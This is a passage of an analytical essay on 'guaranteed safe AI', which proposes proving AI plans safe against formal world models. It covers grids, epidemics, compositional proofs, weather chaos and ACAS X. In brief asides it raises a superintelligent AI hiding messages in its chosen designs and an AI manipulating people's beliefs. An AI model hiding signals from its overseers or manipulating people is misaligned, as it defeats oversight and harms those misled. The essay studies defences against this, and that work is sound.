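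Even this example needs some biology, because a mask can leak or contain a toxic fibre, but a list of permitted materials and a filtration test would cover much of that. A reviewer of Kolly and Segerie raised a more serious objection, finding it "quite implausible" that anyone could build and run a provably safe robot factory with this approach. The reviewer considered such a factory a minimal requirement for useful AI. Masks are an easier product than robots because a robot can do many different things after it leaves the factory. But Dalrymple proposed a factory that makes mask factories all over the world. Its products also build things, so the proof has to cover what they could build.

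### Three harms compared

The table applies these ideas to three harms. The middle column lists what a model must represent, and the last column lists what a modeller can cover with a rough limit.

| Harm | Mechanisms the model must contain | What a crude bound can cover |
|---|---|---|
| Grid collapse | How load moves to other lines when one fails; how generators and safety switches respond; causes that hit several stations at once; attacks on control software | Customers' demand, through a cap on the total and on how fast it rises; weather, within stated extremes |
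| Engineered epidemic | How the AI's outputs could help someone obtain a dangerous organism; routes out of a laboratory; if some release is acceptable, transmission and the public response | How ill each infected person becomes, by assuming the worst |
| Mass manipulation | How messages change what people believe and do; how people pass them on; how media and governments react | How many people the AI can reach, and how often |

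For an epidemic, the modeller can sometimes leave out the later steps in the chain of causes. Dalrymple observes that an air gap works in biology too: if no particles can travel from the laboratory to the air people breathe, they can't infect anyone that way. If the model proves this, the modeller can assume that any escape would be a catastrophe and leave out epidemiology. But an air gap doesn't stop a design sent as a file. If the AI designs sequences for other laboratories to make, the model also has to cover what those sequences do, or the specification has to forbid the work.

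Dalrymple and colleagues mention DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens. It takes little biology to prove that such a machine won't make any sequence on a list, but a lot to decide which sequences belong on the list.

Manipulation offers no comparable point at which to stop modeling, because the AI's output, a message, itself causes the harm. The reply that guessed at Dalrymple's view proposed modeling chemistry and physics in detail and economics and politics more coarsely, without simulating millions of people. That makes sense if the harm is removing someone's oxygen, but not if it depends on changing what people believe. Capping the number of recipients is a poor substitute, since one message to the right official may do more damage than a million advertisements. The commenter who asked about zero-days did not know how to begin proving that a statement won't persuade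 people in ways they would have rejected beforehand.

Modellers can avoid much of this problem by not letting the AI talk. A dispatcher that can output only a number of megawatts for each power station has little opportunity to persuade anyone, though it also can't explain its decisions to the engineers who work with it.

### What the shortcuts cost

Forbidding whatever a model is uncertain about also forbids useful work. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Guaranteed Safe AI?*, a 2024 interview, Ammann described a toxicity model so simple that it is uncertain about every substance and therefore would stop anyone from making anything. Her own proposal for screening viruses checks whether any of their proteins could help them enter a human cell, and she acknowledges that it would also reject some helpful gene therapies. Similarly, according to Kolly and Segerie, Dalrymple expected the 2022 plan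 to protect people from violence and pandemics but probably not from cancer, because treating cancer means crossing the boundary of the body, which the specification requires the AI to respect.

Scientific discovery is an especially difficult case. The interviewer, Nathan Labenz, asked how the current model could govern an AI whose job is to improve that model, and cited the Go program whose most famous move no human would have played. Ammann replied that a model of Go doesn't prevent surprising moves. This is right, but the rules of Go are complete, so a planner can search indefinitely without leaving the model. An AI that studies a new class of drugs has to try things whose effects nobody can yet bound.

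Dalrymple argued in the comments under his 2022 post that most large effects on the world come from engineering rather than new science. In his view, the model would mostly consolidate what scientists already understand, and the AI's ingenuity would go into designs. This is plausible for masks and power grids, where new designs can rely on known physics, but less convincing for medicine, where much of the relevant science is missing. Another commenter worried that proposals of this kind risk "playing shell games with the generator of large effects on the world" by moving the dangerous capability from one component to another without dealing with it.

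Refusing to act can also do harm. An AI can safely stay away from CERN, but Dalrymple and colleagues note that switching off a self-driving car's controller on the road would be unsafe. The backup controller that takes over has fewer safety requirements and makes weaker assumptions about its surroundings, but it still has some of both. So the builders need a second, rougher model for the situations that the main model doesn't cover.

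Worst-case reasoning also favours a known harm over an unknown one. Suppose a patient has a 30 percent chance of dying without treatment, and a new drug would probably reduce this to 5 percent. If the model has no bound on the drug's side effects, the worst case with the drug is certain death. A planner that picks the option with the mildest worst case will withhold the drug.

Changing the specification doesn't fix this. Ammann's 2026 programme thesis keeps the idea of limiting harm relative to what would happen if the AI did nothing. By that measure, withholding the drug is safe because it adds no harm, but the patient still has a 30 percent chance of dying. For the patient to get the drug, the specification must also require the AI to help, and the model must then bound the drug's effects. If the AI is a controller already running a grid, its builders also have to decide what "doing nothing"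 means, such as keeping the last settings or handing control to a human operator.

### Which tasks are left

Like Dalrymple, Ammann would use the approach where the science is solid and chaotic dynamics don't dominate. Her examples include managing electricity grids, supply chains and research and development processes, along with verified hardware and software. She considers it a poor fit for chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain for a formal definition of safety. It is also a poor fit for problems that depend on what individual people do, unless their differences average out. A grid operator can often rely on averages, since one household's kettle hardly affects total demand, but a negotiator can't. (Ben Goldhaber, who was interviewed with her in 2024, would say "not yet" about chatbots.)

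Her 2026 thesis also lists climate, epidemiology and macroeconomics, but for these fields the goal is to make complex scientific models easier to audit and more useful for decisions, not to certify an AI that acts on its own. The thesis suggests checking such models for consistency instead of correctness. Two years earlier, Dalrymple and colleagues had included among their examples an AI that stabilises the climate through geoengineering, with a proof that its plans don't harm the ecosystem. The newer goal seems more realistic to me, but a consistent model can still be wrong about the climate, so consistency doesn't guarantee safety.

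Dalrymple's estimate of 5 to 12 percent of GDP covers a narrower class, tasks whose specification has a unique solution. He gave the figure to The Cognitive Revolution and has published no derivation of it, so it is best treated as an expert's guess. He added that AI could do far more without the restriction to such tasks.

The uniqueness requirement is meant to stop a superintelligent AI from hiding anything in its answer. Many mask designs might meet a given cost, weight and filtration target, and an AI that chose freely among them could engrave a hidden message in one. Dalrymple would therefore add a ranked list of perhaps fifty tiebreakers, such as the smoothest shape and the most uniform curvature, until only one design is left. The AI would have to prove that its answer is the single best one, and could then influence people only by giving that answer or refusing to.

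The estimate therefore doesn't measure how much of the economy people can model. The share of tasks open to verification could be larger than the estimate, because a grid dispatcher can be safe even if many schedules would be acceptable. It could also be smaller, because a specification with a unique solution is no use if the model behind it is wrong. Ammann mentions a looser alternative to uniqueness, which is to limit how much information the AI's choice among acceptable solutions can carry.

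### Ambitious plans need wide models

The 2022 plan can use few of these ways to narrow what the model covers. It was supposed to end a period of global danger, and Kolly and Segerie give "nanobots everywhere or a very persuasive chatbot" as examples of how an AI might do so. The nanobots would affect the whole biosphere, and the chatbot would act by changing the beliefs of millions of people. With a time limit of decades, the model can't treat technology or governments as fixed either.

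davidad's post describes how to score harm. While the AI is building planetary-scale infrastructure, only the harm that its own actions add counts. This exception is for an initial period, which implies that harm from other causes counts afterwards. The model would then have to include what rival developers, armies and laboratories might do, since protecting people from them is the point of the plan. An AI that only runs a grid needs to consider such actors only in so far as they might attack the grid.

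By 2026 Dalrymple was aiming for something more modest. He expected some rogue AIs to exist whatever anyone did, and he wanted verified tools that make society harder to damage, such as secure software and factories for protective equipment. These tools need much smaller models, partly because the social questions are left to people. A certificate for a mask factory doesn't cover whether governments distribute the masks or people wear them, yet the protection depends on both.

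Many small models might add up to a wide one. In an interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Goldhaber described an "oil spot strategy" of starting with infrastructure and software, then spreading to messier areas as the tools improve. Ammann similarly expects that many narrow applications could together have a wide reach. She cautioned in the interview that narrow systems still interact with the rest of the world, so each model has to include uncertainty about what happens at its boundary.

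That uncertainty grows as the applications multiply. Suppose an AI charges the electric vans at one depot whenever power is cheap. The depot draws 50 kilowatts, too little to move the price, so the AI's model can ignore the depot's effect on it. If ten thousand depots install the same system, they can all start charging within five minutes of a price drop and add 500 megawatts of demand. The dispatcher's proof would then no longer apply, because it assumed a rise of at most 200 megawatts.

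## How could one formal model join many sciences and scales?

The proof for the grid dispatcher needed only arithmetic and a few limits, but a proof about how a blackout develops would need several kinds of mathematics. Engineers usually describe the initial failure of two power stations with a Markov chain, a list of states with the probabilities of moving between them. The grid's frequency then drops according to a differential equation. Once it has dropped far enough, relays disconnect some customers, and a different equation applies. Hybrid automata describe this mixture of sudden switches and smooth change. Repair crews and spare transformers suit a Petri net, in which tokens stand for resources and an event can happen only when the tokens it needs are in place. The demand forecast may be a probabilistic program, which is code that makes random choices.

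Each formalism has its own semantics, the rules that determine what its models mean. A Markov chain yields probabilities for sequences of states, and a differential equation yields a curve. A basic Petri net yields the orders in which events can happen, without probabilities or clock times. If one step of a proof ends with a probability and the next starts from a curve, someone has to define how the two fit together. Engineers can do this by hand for a single project, but seven formalisms make 21 pairs, and a mistake in any pair's definition could invalidate a proof that uses it.

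### What a common language must do

Kolly and Segerie reported in 2023 that Dalrymple was looking for a single formalism to cover seven existing ones: random, stochastic, and stochastic partial differential equations; continuous-time and discrete-time Markov chains; probabilistic graphical models; and probabilistic logic programming. They call such a formalism a *meta-ontology*, roughly a language in which people can define and combine modelling languages. Time, space and the system's state could each be discrete or continuous, in any combination.

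The language also had to express several explanations of the same thing at different levels of detail. For example, an engineer can find a power line's capacity in a handbook or calculate it from the heat equation. The handbook is quicker, but only the equation covers an unusually hot, windless day. In ordinary weather both apply, so the model has to specify how closely they should agree.

Ammann's 2026 thesis keeps this goal, arguing that committing to any one existing language would limit the applications too early. The thesis sets these requirements:

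- The set of possible states may be infinite, continuous and even infinite-dimensional. It only has to be *σ-compact*, which means that a countable number of compact pieces cover it. The real line qualifies because the intervals from −n to n cover it.
- Changes may be deterministic, random or nondeterministic. In the last case several things can happen and the model gives no probabilities for them.
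- The language must express Knightian uncertainty as well as ordinary probabilities.
- It must also express specifications, certificates and neural networks. A network is a continuous function, so it fits in easily, but its internal structure should remain visible so that algorithms can exploit it.

Ammann compares the ambition to Edgar Codd's 1970 relational model, the basis of the database language SQL. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, the theory teams had to produce a roughly dissertation-length definition of these languages.

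A language this general could be hard to use. Kolly and Segerie worry that scientists would struggle to check their own field's contribution once someone had translated it. For example, an epidemiologist might miss a wrong infection rate that they would have noticed in a familiar equation.

### Parts, interfaces and wiring

Ammann bets that category theory can provide the foundation. This branch of mathematics studies how things combine and relate, largely regardless of what they are made of. In category theory, circuits, Petri nets and hybrid automata are all diagrams, meaning collections of objects related by specific rules.

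*Towards a double operadic theory of systems* (Libkind and Myers, 2025) applies category theory to systems made of parts. Each part affects its surroundings only through its *interface*, and a wiring pattern specifies which interfaces connect to which. Wiring parts together produces a system with its own interface, so it can become a part of a larger system. The wiring pattern is a mathematical object separate from the parts, so mathematicians can prove facts about it before anyone chooses the parts.

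Their theory also includes maps between systems, such as the map from a detailed model to a coarser one. It is called "double" because it has both wiring, which combines systems on the same level, and maps, which connect different levels. The two must be compatible, so if someone replaces each part with a coarser version in a way that respects the connections, wiring the coarse parts together gives a coarser version of the original whole.

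A *compositionality theorem* derives facts about a whole system from facts about its parts and how those parts are connected. Libkind and Myers concede that such theorems cannot always describe everything the whole does. For example, two generators that are each stable alone can oscillate against each other once a power line connects them.

The theory covers Petri nets, which combine by gluing pieces together, control systems, which combine by feeding outputs into inputs, and physical systems that share variables. Even with all of these in a common form, a modeller connecting the repair crews' Petri net to the frequency equation still has to decide how a finished repair changes the equation. The theory provides a precise test of whether a translation between formalisms preserves how the parts are connected, but it can't determine whether the translation describes the grid accurately.

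Uncertainty has been harder to include. Wang's *Nondeterministic Behaviours in Double Categorical Systems Theory* (2025) found problems with how earlier versions of the theory treated the possible histories of a nondeterministic system. His replacement can also represent imprecise probability, though he describes its use for safer AI as "still hypothetical at this stage". *Clock systems for stochastic and non-deterministic categorical systems theories* (2026) continued this work.

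### Two areas that rely on each other

*Assume-guarantee reasoning* means proving a property of a whole system from guarantees about each part, which hold under stated assumptions about the other parts. It suits models that join several sciences because each guarantee need describe only what crosses the interface between parts. *Stochastic Assume-Guarantee Contracts for Cyber-Physical System Design Under Probabilistic Requirements* (2017) points out that the behaviour a guarantee describes can come from a differential equation or an automaton.

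Imagine a grid with two areas, North and South, connected by a power line. British rules require the frequency to stay within 0.5 hertz of 50 after any loss of supply up to 1,320 megawatts, according to Wooding, Lavaei and Soudjani (2023), in *Formal Control of New England 39-Bus Test System*. Let x and y be the deviations from 50 hertz in North and South. Suppose that one second later they are

x′ = 0.5x + 0.3y + d
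y′ = 0.5y + 0.3x + e

where the disturbances d and e never exceed 0.05 hertz in either direction. (The equations are invented.)

North's engineers assume that South's deviation is at most 0.5 now. They promise that if North's deviation is also at most 0.5 now, it will be at most 0.5 a second later. The promise holds because North's deviation a second later can be at most 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.45. South's engineers make the same assumption and promise with North and South swapped.

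If North affected South but not the other way round, we could prove North safe first and then use that result for South. Here each promise relies on the other, which could make the argument circular. If the engineers promised only that each area is within its limits whenever the other is, both promises would hold even when both areas were outside their limits. Their actual promises avoid this because each is about the next second and relies only on the present one. If both areas start within 0.5, both are within 0.5 after one second, therefore after two, and so on.

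If the coupling rises from 0.3 to 0.6, each area still settles down when its neighbour holds steady. But when both deviations are equal, they grow by 10 percent a second even without a disturbance. The proof correctly fails because the largest possible value is now 0.25 + 0.30 + 0.05 = 0.60, which exceeds the limit, and no other shared limit would work either.

Control engineers have a general test for such loops, the *small-gain condition*, which requires an effect to come back smaller after travelling round the loop. With the weaker coupling, a lasting deviation of 1 hertz in one area eventually causes 0.3 / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6 hertz in the other, so an effect that travels round the loop comes back at 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 of its original size and dies out. With the stronger coupling, it comes back at 1.44 times its original size. The usual small-gain theorems concern stability and don't carry over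 directly to safety limits, but *Small-Gain Theorem for Safety Verification of Interconnected Systems* (Lyu, Xu and Hong, 2020) proves a version for safety limits.

### Certificates that compose

*Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (Capucci and Myers, 2026) proves that the North–South argument works for any number of parts and any wiring pattern that meets the paper's conditions. The parts are *Moore machines*, systems whose output depends only on their current state and whose input affects the next state. Input therefore affects output only after a delay, like the one-second delay that made the circular promises valid.

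A part has a certificate if, whenever its state is safe, its output satisfies its guarantee, and its next state is also safe provided its input satisfies its assumption. The wiring has a certificate if the parts' guarantees, together with the modeller's assumptions about the outside world, imply every part's assumption and the guarantee for the whole system. When all the parts and the wiring have certificates, the assembled system has one of the same kind as its parts, so engineers can use it as a part in a larger system without redoing the proof.

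A second rule connects levels of detail. If a map turns a fine model into a coarse one, and the coarse model has a certificate, then the fine model has one too. The coarse model has to reproduce the fine model's simplified behaviour exactly at every step, whereas a sound abstraction may allow more than the fine model can do.

The rules apply to guarantees that a system that starts safe will stay safe. Capucci and Myers leave more complicated guarantees, such as that every alarm eventually gets a response, for later work. They also want to develop the case of random systems that the controller only partly observes, which would include most real grids.

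Continuous time is harder because there is no "next second". *Contract-Based Design for Hybrid Dynamical Systems and Invariance Properties* (Belamfedel Alaoui and Saoud, 2024) gives an example where the circular argument fails. In a simplified version, a component outputs its state x, which starts at 0 and changes at a rate equal to the cube root of the input. If the input stays at 0, so does the state, so the component satisfies the contract "assuming the input is 0, the output is guaranteed to be 0". When the output is connected to the input, the state can still stay at 0 forever, but x = (2t/3)^(3/2) also solves the equation, and it leaves 0 immediately. In that solution, the assumption and the guarantee both hold at time zero and both fail at every later moment, so the guarantee never fails while the assumption still holds.

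Belamfedel Alaoui and Saoud show that the circular argument is valid if each guarantee holds at the start, covers a range that includes its boundary, and always outlasts its assumption by some positive time, however short. If this extra time has a fixed minimum length, the second-by-second argument works again with steps of that length. *Compositional Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Tasks via Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2022) uses such an induction. A margin also works because frequency can't jump. Each area can guarantee a deviation of at most 0.45 hertz while assuming only that its neighbour stays within 0.5.

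For differential equations, Capucci and Myers prove a separate result about systems near an equilibrium, a state in which nothing changes. It uses a *Lyapunov function*, an energy-like quantity φ that is zero at the equilibrium and positive elsewhere. With suitable scaling, the certificate requires

rate of change of φ ≤ α(input) − (φ − λ(φ))

where α measures how hard the input pushes and λ is the *slack*, the part of the system's tendency to settle that its connections have used up. The whole system settles if φ − λ(φ) still increases without limit as φ grows. Slacks add up with every connection. In the simplest case, where each slack is a fixed fraction of φ, connections that use up 0.3 and 0.5 leave 0.2. Another connection that uses up 0.3 leaves nothing, and the proof fails even if the real system is stable.

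This result requires exact equations and a known equilibrium, and its local form covers only a limited region around that equilibrium. It therefore suits a grid recovering from small disturbances better than one that is already collapsing.

### From a detailed model to a coarse one

Exact matches between levels are rare, so engineers usually prove a limit on the size of the mismatch. Wooding and colleagues did this for a standard test model of the New England grid, which has ten generators and which they divided into three areas with nine variables each. Computing a verified controller directly from nine variables would have taken far too much time and memory, so they replaced one area with a three-variable model.

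They proved that the frequency in the small model always stays within 0.1019 hertz of the frequency in the large one. They then tightened the safety limits by that amount, so instead of staying between 0.35 hertz below normal and 0.5 above it, the frequency in the small model had to stay between 0.2481 below and 0.3981 above. Any controller that keeps the small model within the tighter limits also keeps the large model within the original ones, provided that disturbances are measurable and stay within a known bound. The computation took 77 minutes. After the simulated loss of a 100-megawatt generator, the frequency would have dropped by 0.6872 hertz without control, but the controller kept it within the limits. The largest difference between the two models in simulation was 0.0541 hertz, about half the proven bound.

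The bound is roughly the rate at which differences between the two models arise, divided by the rate at which they die out. If differences didn't die out, this method would give no bound. The controller therefore spends part of its effort steering the large model towards the small one. More drastic simplification gives a larger error, and Wooding and colleagues report that reducing all 27 variables of the grid at once generally makes the error very large. *Compositional Construction of Approximate Abstractions of Interconnected Control Systems* (2015) therefore simplifies the parts separately and uses a small-gain condition to bound the error of the whole.

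All of this connects one model to another. The nine-variable model is mostly a linear approximation that software extracted from a larger simulation, and Wooding and colleagues give no comparable bound on how much its behavior differs from that of the actual turbines and power lines in New England.

### Checking a neural network against an equation

Substituting a neural network's solution back into its equation, as Dalrymple suggests, shows how badly the solution fits the equation, but not directly how far it is from the true answer. Suppose the frequency deviation u follows the equation

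u′ = −0.5u + g(t)

where u′ is now its rate of change per second and g(t) is a known disturbance. The network proposes a curve v. Substituting v into the equation gives the *residual*

r(t) = v′ + 0.5v − g(t)

which is zero everywhere if v is an exact solution. Subtracting the true equation shows that the error E = v − u follows E′ = −0.5E + r(t). The residual acts like an input that pushes the error away from zero, while the term −0.5E pulls it back. If the residual never exceeds R and the curve starts at the right value, the error never exceeds R / 0.5. A residual of at most 0.01 hertz per second therefore guarantees an error of at most 0.02 hertz, however long the period.

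Changing the sign makes a large difference. For u′ = +0.5u + g(t), the same residual allows an error of 0.02 × (e^(0.5t) − 1), which after 20 seconds is about 440 hertz. A small residual implies a lastingly small error only if the equation is stable. For a nonlinear equation u′ = f(u, t), a sufficient condition is that some λ > 0 satisfies

(f(a, t) − f(b, t)) · (a − b) ≤ −λ|a − b|²

for all states a and b and all times t. Any two solutions then approach each other at a rate of at least λ, and the error is at most R/λ. Stability around a single equilibrium is not enough, because the network's curve may pass through regions where nearby solutions separate. Without the condition, the residual can still give a useful bound over a short period.

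The bound R also has to hold at every moment. Developers typically train such networks by making the residual small at sample points, which can miss a short spike between them. In the stable equation above, a residual of 10 hertz per second lasting a tenth of a second shifts the answer by almost 1 hertz. The verifier therefore needs a proof that R holds over the entire interval, and it must also check the starting value. These checks show only that v nearly solves the equation, so someone still has to judge whether the equation describes the real system accurately enough.

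### Connections missing from the diagram

Composition rules require that parts affect each other only through their interfaces. The mathematical parts meet this requirement by definition, but the real parts they represent meet it only if the modeller has included every connection that matters.

Real disasters often spread through connections that planners left out. During a cold spell in Texas in February 2021, utilities reduced demand by cutting power, including to some facilities that supplied gas to power stations. Many of these facilities were not on the utilities' lists of critical customers. If a model included the flow of gas to the power stations but left out the flow of electricity to the gas facilities, its conclusion about the whole system could be false even if every part had a valid certificate and the connections between parts passed their check.

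Modellers also remove connections on purpose. In one version of their three-area grid, Wooding and colleagues assume that the frequency is always the same everywhere. The power flowing between areas depends on the difference in frequency, so this assumption removes the connection and lets them design each controller separately. This approximation is common, but frequencies can briefly differ after a sudden fault, when the controllers matter most. Their other version keeps the connection and treats the frequencies of neighbouring areas as disturbances.

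Missing connections are especially easy to overlook when the parts are random. In Capucci and Myers's definition, if two random systems aren't connected, their random events are independent. That same assumption failed when the gas plants froze together. If two control centres depend on one phone network, the modeller has to add the network as a third part and connect it to both.

A margin protects against small omissions. In the North–South example, the worst case was 0.45 hertz and the limit was 0.5, so a forgotten influence that adds at most 0.05 hertz each second does no harm, but a larger one invalidates the proof.

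Dividing a model into parts can also loosen its bounds. If each of 1,000 parts has a one-in-a-million chance per day of failing to meet its guarantee, and nothing more is known about how the failures are related, the best upper bound for the whole is one in 1,000 per day, which is ten times the limit in the dispatcher's specification.

Errors also add up across levels of detail. Wooding and colleagues wanted the frequency to return to a range 0.8 hertz wide, and their simplification narrowed this range by 0.1019 hertz on each side. Four such simplifications in a row would leave no range, so no controller could pass. Verifying larger pieces at once would avoid some of this loss, but nine variables were already too many for their method to handle directly.

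## Can physical systems be modelled well enough?

The hypothesis ought to do best in physics. In his 2026 interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Dalrymple argued that the laws a proof would need are few and almost certainly right. Scientists prefer the simplest theory that fits, and for centuries theories chosen this way have kept working in new situations. Physicists have also tested today's theories at energies and lengths many orders of magnitude beyond anything that affects a bridge or a power station. Dalrymple accepts that another revolution in physics may come but thinks it is a long way off.

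Engineering designs are far more complicated than these laws (a graphics chip has billions of components), but a proof about a design can still rest on the laws. Dalrymple gives the example that if a system's energy is limited, thermodynamics makes large random fluctuations exponentially improbable. Such bounds can be very strong. The chance that the random motion of molecules at room temperature will lift a one-gram bolt by a millimetre is roughly e^(−2.4 × 10¹⁵), and the calculation uses only the bolt's weight, the height and the temperature.

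Bolts come loose because of vibration, rust or bad threads. Energy conservation limits how much damage a flywheel can do when it breaks, but we can't use it to predict how likely the flywheel is to break.

### Simple laws and fitted constants

Dalrymple concedes that some of the known laws are not in a form that computers can handle. The equations for the flow of air are short, but no weather model can follow every gust. Most AI weather models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives that model's resolution as about 31 kilometres. The model uses formulas to approximate how anything smaller, such as a single thundercloud, affects the larger scales.

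Materials raise the same difficulty. Quantum mechanics governs a crack in a turbine blade, but engineers predict the crack's growth with a formula whose constants they fit to tests on samples of the alloy. A blade with a casting defect may be weaker than any of the samples, and the success of quantum mechanics is no evidence that a particular blade is free of defects. A modeller can still write a sound assumption, such as "no blade has a crack longer than one millimetre", but its truth depends on how well the factory's inspectors find cracks.

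So a physical world model consists of a few excellent laws and many fitted numbers, and a proof is only as reliable as the least accurate number it uses. Verification research sometimes drops the laws. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a task in which tools must prove that a neural network keeps a small drone stable. To make the problem easier, its designers replaced the drone's equations of motion with a second neural network trained to approximate them. A successful proof is therefore about the second network, and someone would have to bound the approximation error to extend it to the original equations, let alone to a drone.

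### What a better measurement buys

Even perfect equations can't predict what a system will do without data on its starting state. Andrew Dickson objects that a prover would need "sufficiently detailed and complete initial conditions data" about the relevant parts of the world. Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* answers that only a deterministic model needs complete data. A model that works with sets of states can start from every state that fits the measurements, and often the proof only has to show that some variable stays below a limit.

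Her answer works well when the system pulls its possible states together, as a well-controlled grid does with its frequency. In a chaotic system they spread apart. Suppose a small error δ in the starting measurement doubles every D days, and a forecast is useless once the error reaches Δ. The forecast then lasts

T = D × log₂(Δ/δ)

days. A measurement ten times better adds D × log₂10, or about 3.3 doubling times. If errors double every two days, this is 6.6 extra days, and the next tenfold improvement buys only another 6.6. A fifteen-year forecast would have to survive about 2,740 doublings, so the starting error would have to be smaller than the tolerable one by a factor of about 10⁸²⁵.

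The real atmosphere is even harder to predict. In the physics-based models that Hassanzadeh and colleagues examined, the smallest errors grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two, because disturbances at small scales spread to larger ones. This is the butterfly effect in its strict sense, and it means that each improvement in measurement extends the forecast by less than the one before. If the first tenfold improvement added four days and each later one added half as much as the last, even infinite precision would add only eight days in total.

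### Bounding what nobody can forecast

Chaos makes long-range forecasts unreliable, but we may still be able to say how often something happens. Suppose we take a number between 0 and 1, double it, drop the whole-number part and repeat, so that 0.3 becomes 0.6, then 0.2, then 0.4. Any error doubles at every step, so if we know the starting number to three decimal places, we can predict nothing useful after about ten steps.

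If the starting number is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the probability that the number is above 0.99 is 1 percent at every step, including step one million. To land above 0.99, it must have been either between 0.495 and 0.5 or above 0.995 one step earlier, and these two ranges together are exactly as wide as the range from 0.99 to 1. Even if we don't know the starting distribution exactly, the same argument shows that the probability is at most 3 percent at every step, as long as the probability of starting in any range is no more than three times the range's width.

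The bound assumes that nobody picks the starting number. Some starting numbers lead to values that are nearly always above 0.99, and someone who could choose precisely enough would find them. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) ran a similar search with a weather model. They found that small changes to the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, could produce a storm with a track like that of Hurricane Sandy, which struck the east coast of the United States in 2012. The simulated storm's central pressure was more than 20 hectopascals lower than Sandy's. No such storm is in the record, so the record alone can't show how bad storms can get.

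Dalrymple's example of a provable claim is that the probability of three hurricanes at once is less than 1 percent. The claim is too vague to prove because it doesn't specify a time period. If it means the chance of this happening at some point in a year, it is false, since the Atlantic had three hurricanes at once in September 2017 (Irma, Jose and Katia) and again in 2018 and 2024. It is probably true of a randomly chosen moment.

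A simple bound that doesn't assume hurricanes are independent is too weak to prove that version. The Atlantic has about 27 hurricane days in an average year, counting each storm separately, so three hurricanes can be active at once for at most nine days, or 2.5 percent of the year. Hurricanes share a season and the same warm water, so we can't assume they occur independently and evenly through the year, which would put the probability below 0.01 percent.

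A proof therefore has to limit the bunching. It would be enough to show that pairs of hurricanes coexist for no more than about 11 days a year on average, counting every pair separately, so that three simultaneous hurricanes count as three pairs. If this limit comes from past observations, the result is a statistical estimate that assumes the climate stays as it was, but Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, report that heat records over land are now broken several times more often than they would be in a stable climate. Deriving the limit from physics would require a range for future sea temperatures, a bound on the error of the cloud formulas, and a method for following a whole set of distributions through a model with millions of variables.

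Mathematicians have managed parts of this for much simpler systems. Around 2000, Warwick Tucker used computer-checked error bounds to prove that the Lorenz equations, a highly simplified three-variable model of convection, are chaotic in the way simulations suggest. It follows that almost every starting point near the attractor leads to the same long-run frequencies. Mathematicians have also proved upper limits on the average heat that convection can carry through a layer of fluid. Nobody appears to have proved anything comparable about the frequency of storms in a realistic atmosphere. The hurricane example shows that a model can support a useful question without forecasting the weather, but not yet that anyone can answer that question with a proof.

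### Weather beyond the record

Without a proof that a model is accurate, the best evidence would be a good record of predicting events not used to build it. AI weather models are an interesting test case. They are trained on about forty years of past weather and now rival or beat the best physics-based models on standard scores. But a trained network might become less reliable above the highest temperature ever recorded, a threshold that has no special significance in an equation of motion.

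In a 2026 assessment discussed by Van Velthoven and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues found that three AI models predicted too few broken records and underestimated how far records would be broken. The errors grew the further the weather went past the old record. But each of these models issues a single forecast, close to the average of the possible outcomes. If a perfect forecaster predicts 35 degrees, give or take three, and we check only the days that reached 40, the forecasts will all look too low even though nothing is wrong with them.

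Van Velthoven and colleagues therefore tested four AI systems that each produce dozens of possible futures. They compared the systems' forecasts for land in 2022, two to ten days ahead, with those of the European physics-based ensemble. The AI systems were better on record heat and cold at almost every lead time and margin. Their advantage on wind shrank as the records became more extreme. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, found the same advantage on record heat in every region they considered, and weather station measurements confirmed it. So it is no longer reasonable to say that learned models simply fail outside their training data.

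The evidence on tropical cyclones is more mixed. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) found that the best AI model predicted storm location better than the European ensemble did for about 90 percent of the 41 storms from 2025 that they scored. But the spread of the AI models' forecasts didn't match the real uncertainty, and the models tended to underestimate peak winds several days ahead, which is the dangerous direction of error for a model meant to be sound.

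Scores can also hide whether a model errs towards false alarms or misses. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) found that AI models generally do better when the score penalises false alarms more than misses, while the physics-based model usually does better if one looks only at the extremes that happened. For a safety certificate, false alarms cost money but are much more acceptable than misses. A certificate must also establish smaller probabilities than an ensemble can. If none of 50 simulated futures contains a destructive wind, the true probability could still be about 6 percent, even if the simulations are perfect samples.

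Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained AI models to run the weather backwards, and the models did so with useful skill for 6.5 days, compared with 9.1 days forwards. This should be practically impossible, much as milk can't be unstirred from coffee. The AI models also lacked the butterfly effect, in which tiny errors grow quickly into large ones. The researchers attribute both results, and much of the models' accuracy, to training data that leaves out small and fast processes. One version of the model Pangu-Weather, which moves forward a day at a time, forecast skilfully for 9.3 days. A version that moves an hour at a time did so for only 2.0 days, although the way small errors grew in it was closer to that in physics-based models.

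The coarser version was far better at forecasting, which suggests that a world model can leave out some detail. But it also means that accurate forecasts are weak evidence that a model has the physics right. A verifier needs to know what would happen after an AI intervenes, perhaps in a way nobody has tried, and a model could get that wrong even if it passed every test on past weather.

### A collision-avoidance system

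Proofs about machines are much further along than proofs about weather. One of the most thorough proofs is about ACAS X, a system the US Federal Aviation Administration developed to prevent collisions between aircraft. When another plane comes too close, ACAS X tells the pilot to climb, to descend, or to avoid climbing or descending. It looks up its advice in an enormous table, which its designers computed by optimising over a simplified model of encounters.

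The table was too large to verify directly, so Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues worked out the positions and speeds from which a given instruction, if the pilot follows it, always keeps the aircraft at least 500 feet apart horizontally or 100 feet vertically (*A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, 2016). They proved this with a theorem prover for hybrid systems, then checked whether the table's advice met the conditions.

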